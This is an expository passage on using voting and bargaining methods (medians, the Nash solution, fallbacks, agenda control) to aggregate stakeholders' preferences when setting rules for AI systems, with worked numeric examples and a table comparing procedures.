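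Most rules also involve several numbers, and the medians of those numbers can be impossible to meet together. Suppose a monitoring system can make three kinds of mistake, and with current technology the three error rates add up to at least 6 per cent. The first stakeholder wants limits of 1, 1 and 4 per cent, the second 1, 4 and 1, and the third 4, 1 and 1. Each proposal is feasible, but the median limit for every kind of mistake is 1 per cent, and no system can meet all three limits. If the limits are binding, nobody may use the system, even though every stakeholder proposed limits that would have allowed it.

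Bachmann and colleagues suggest choosing the list of measures by a vote designed to represent different groups fairly. They describe choosing the measures and the limits together as an open problem, and the impossible medians show why it is hard. Choosing the measures also means choosing between goals such as accuracy, fairness and cost.

Bargaining can be combined with the median by making the median the outcome if negotiations fail. Suppose three groups want daily spending limits of 5, 15 and 5 thousand dollars, so the median is 5. In money terms, raising the limit to 15 would be worth 6 to group 2 and would cost the others 2 each. If the groups can pay one another, then under the Nash solution the limit rises to 15 and group 2 pays each of the others about 2.67, which leaves every group about 0.67 better off than under the median.

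Bargaining that starts from the median vote takes account of how strongly people feel, which the median alone ignores, and leaves nobody worse off than under the median. But it removes the median's protection against insincere votes, because a group may vote for a stricter limit than it wants so that it can demand more in return for relaxing it.

### Who fixes the menu and the fallback

Adding rule E changes the outcome of almost every procedure considered here. The table assumes that each group rejects only its last choice and insists on a utility of at least 12, 8 or 6.5.

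| Procedure | With A, B and C | With E added |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on pairs | Cycle | E |
| Reward model trained on all pairs | Equal scores | E |
| Random dictator | One third each | One third each |
| Nash solution with a random dictator as the fallback | One third each | E |
| Lotteries that everyone accepts | None | E, and some mixtures close to it |
| Collective consent with all three tests | Nothing | E |

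Voting and bargaining agree here because E is a good compromise. If E were worth only 10.5, 8.1 and 6.1, it would still be every group's second choice and beat every other rule in a majority vote, but groups 1 and 2 would prefer the random dictator's lottery and refuse to sign. Majority voting can therefore choose a weak compromise that bargainers would reject. Which method is better depends on whether one thinks people should have to accept a lottery as their alternative.

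The developer usually has the most control over the menu of options, because it knows what is technically possible and builds them. Bachmann and colleagues leave the developer out of their list of stakeholders because it decides how the system responds to everybody else. They want a democratic decision, perhaps by a council with expert advisers, on how much weight each group gets. The case for a democratic decision also applies to the menu, since neither a referendum nor a negotiation will choose E if nobody proposes it.

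AI developers can check for this kind of influence more easily than scholars of past votes can. Riker, for example, could not rerun the vote on the Wilmot Proviso with a different agenda. Bachmann and colleagues suggest running a system on many inputs and counting how often it breaks a principle of fair choice, for example by giving people a worse result when they state their preferences than when they stay silent. Developers could also retrain a reward model after leaving out some comparisons or removing duplicates, and see how often the ranking changes. Such tests would show how much the result depends on the procedure, but not whether people had been honest.

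The fallback is harder to test because choosing one is largely a moral question. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use. That favours whoever benefits from the current system, as in the earlier case where group 1 could keep rule A by refusing to replace it. Dalrymple wants AI systems to have a shutdown timer so that people can periodically change course. If the groups' rule expired along with the AI system, the fallback would return to 0 for everyone, and group 1 could no longer keep A by doing nothing.

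The AI system could also work out the agreement itself. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems approximate the agreements that people would reach, using quicker methods where full negotiation would take too many resources. This could help with the many small decisions that no committee will discuss, and it avoids the problem of false reports because people don't submit any. However, people have not consented to an agreement just because a system predicts it or a formula produces it.

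The system would also need to assume a fallback in order to predict what people would accept. If it assumes that everyone gets 0 without a deal, the Nash solution for the three groups is again the 68–32 lottery between A and B. If it assumes a random dictator, each rule gets a third. Telling the system to find a deal that benefits everyone doesn't settle which deal to choose, because both leave every group better off than having no rule.
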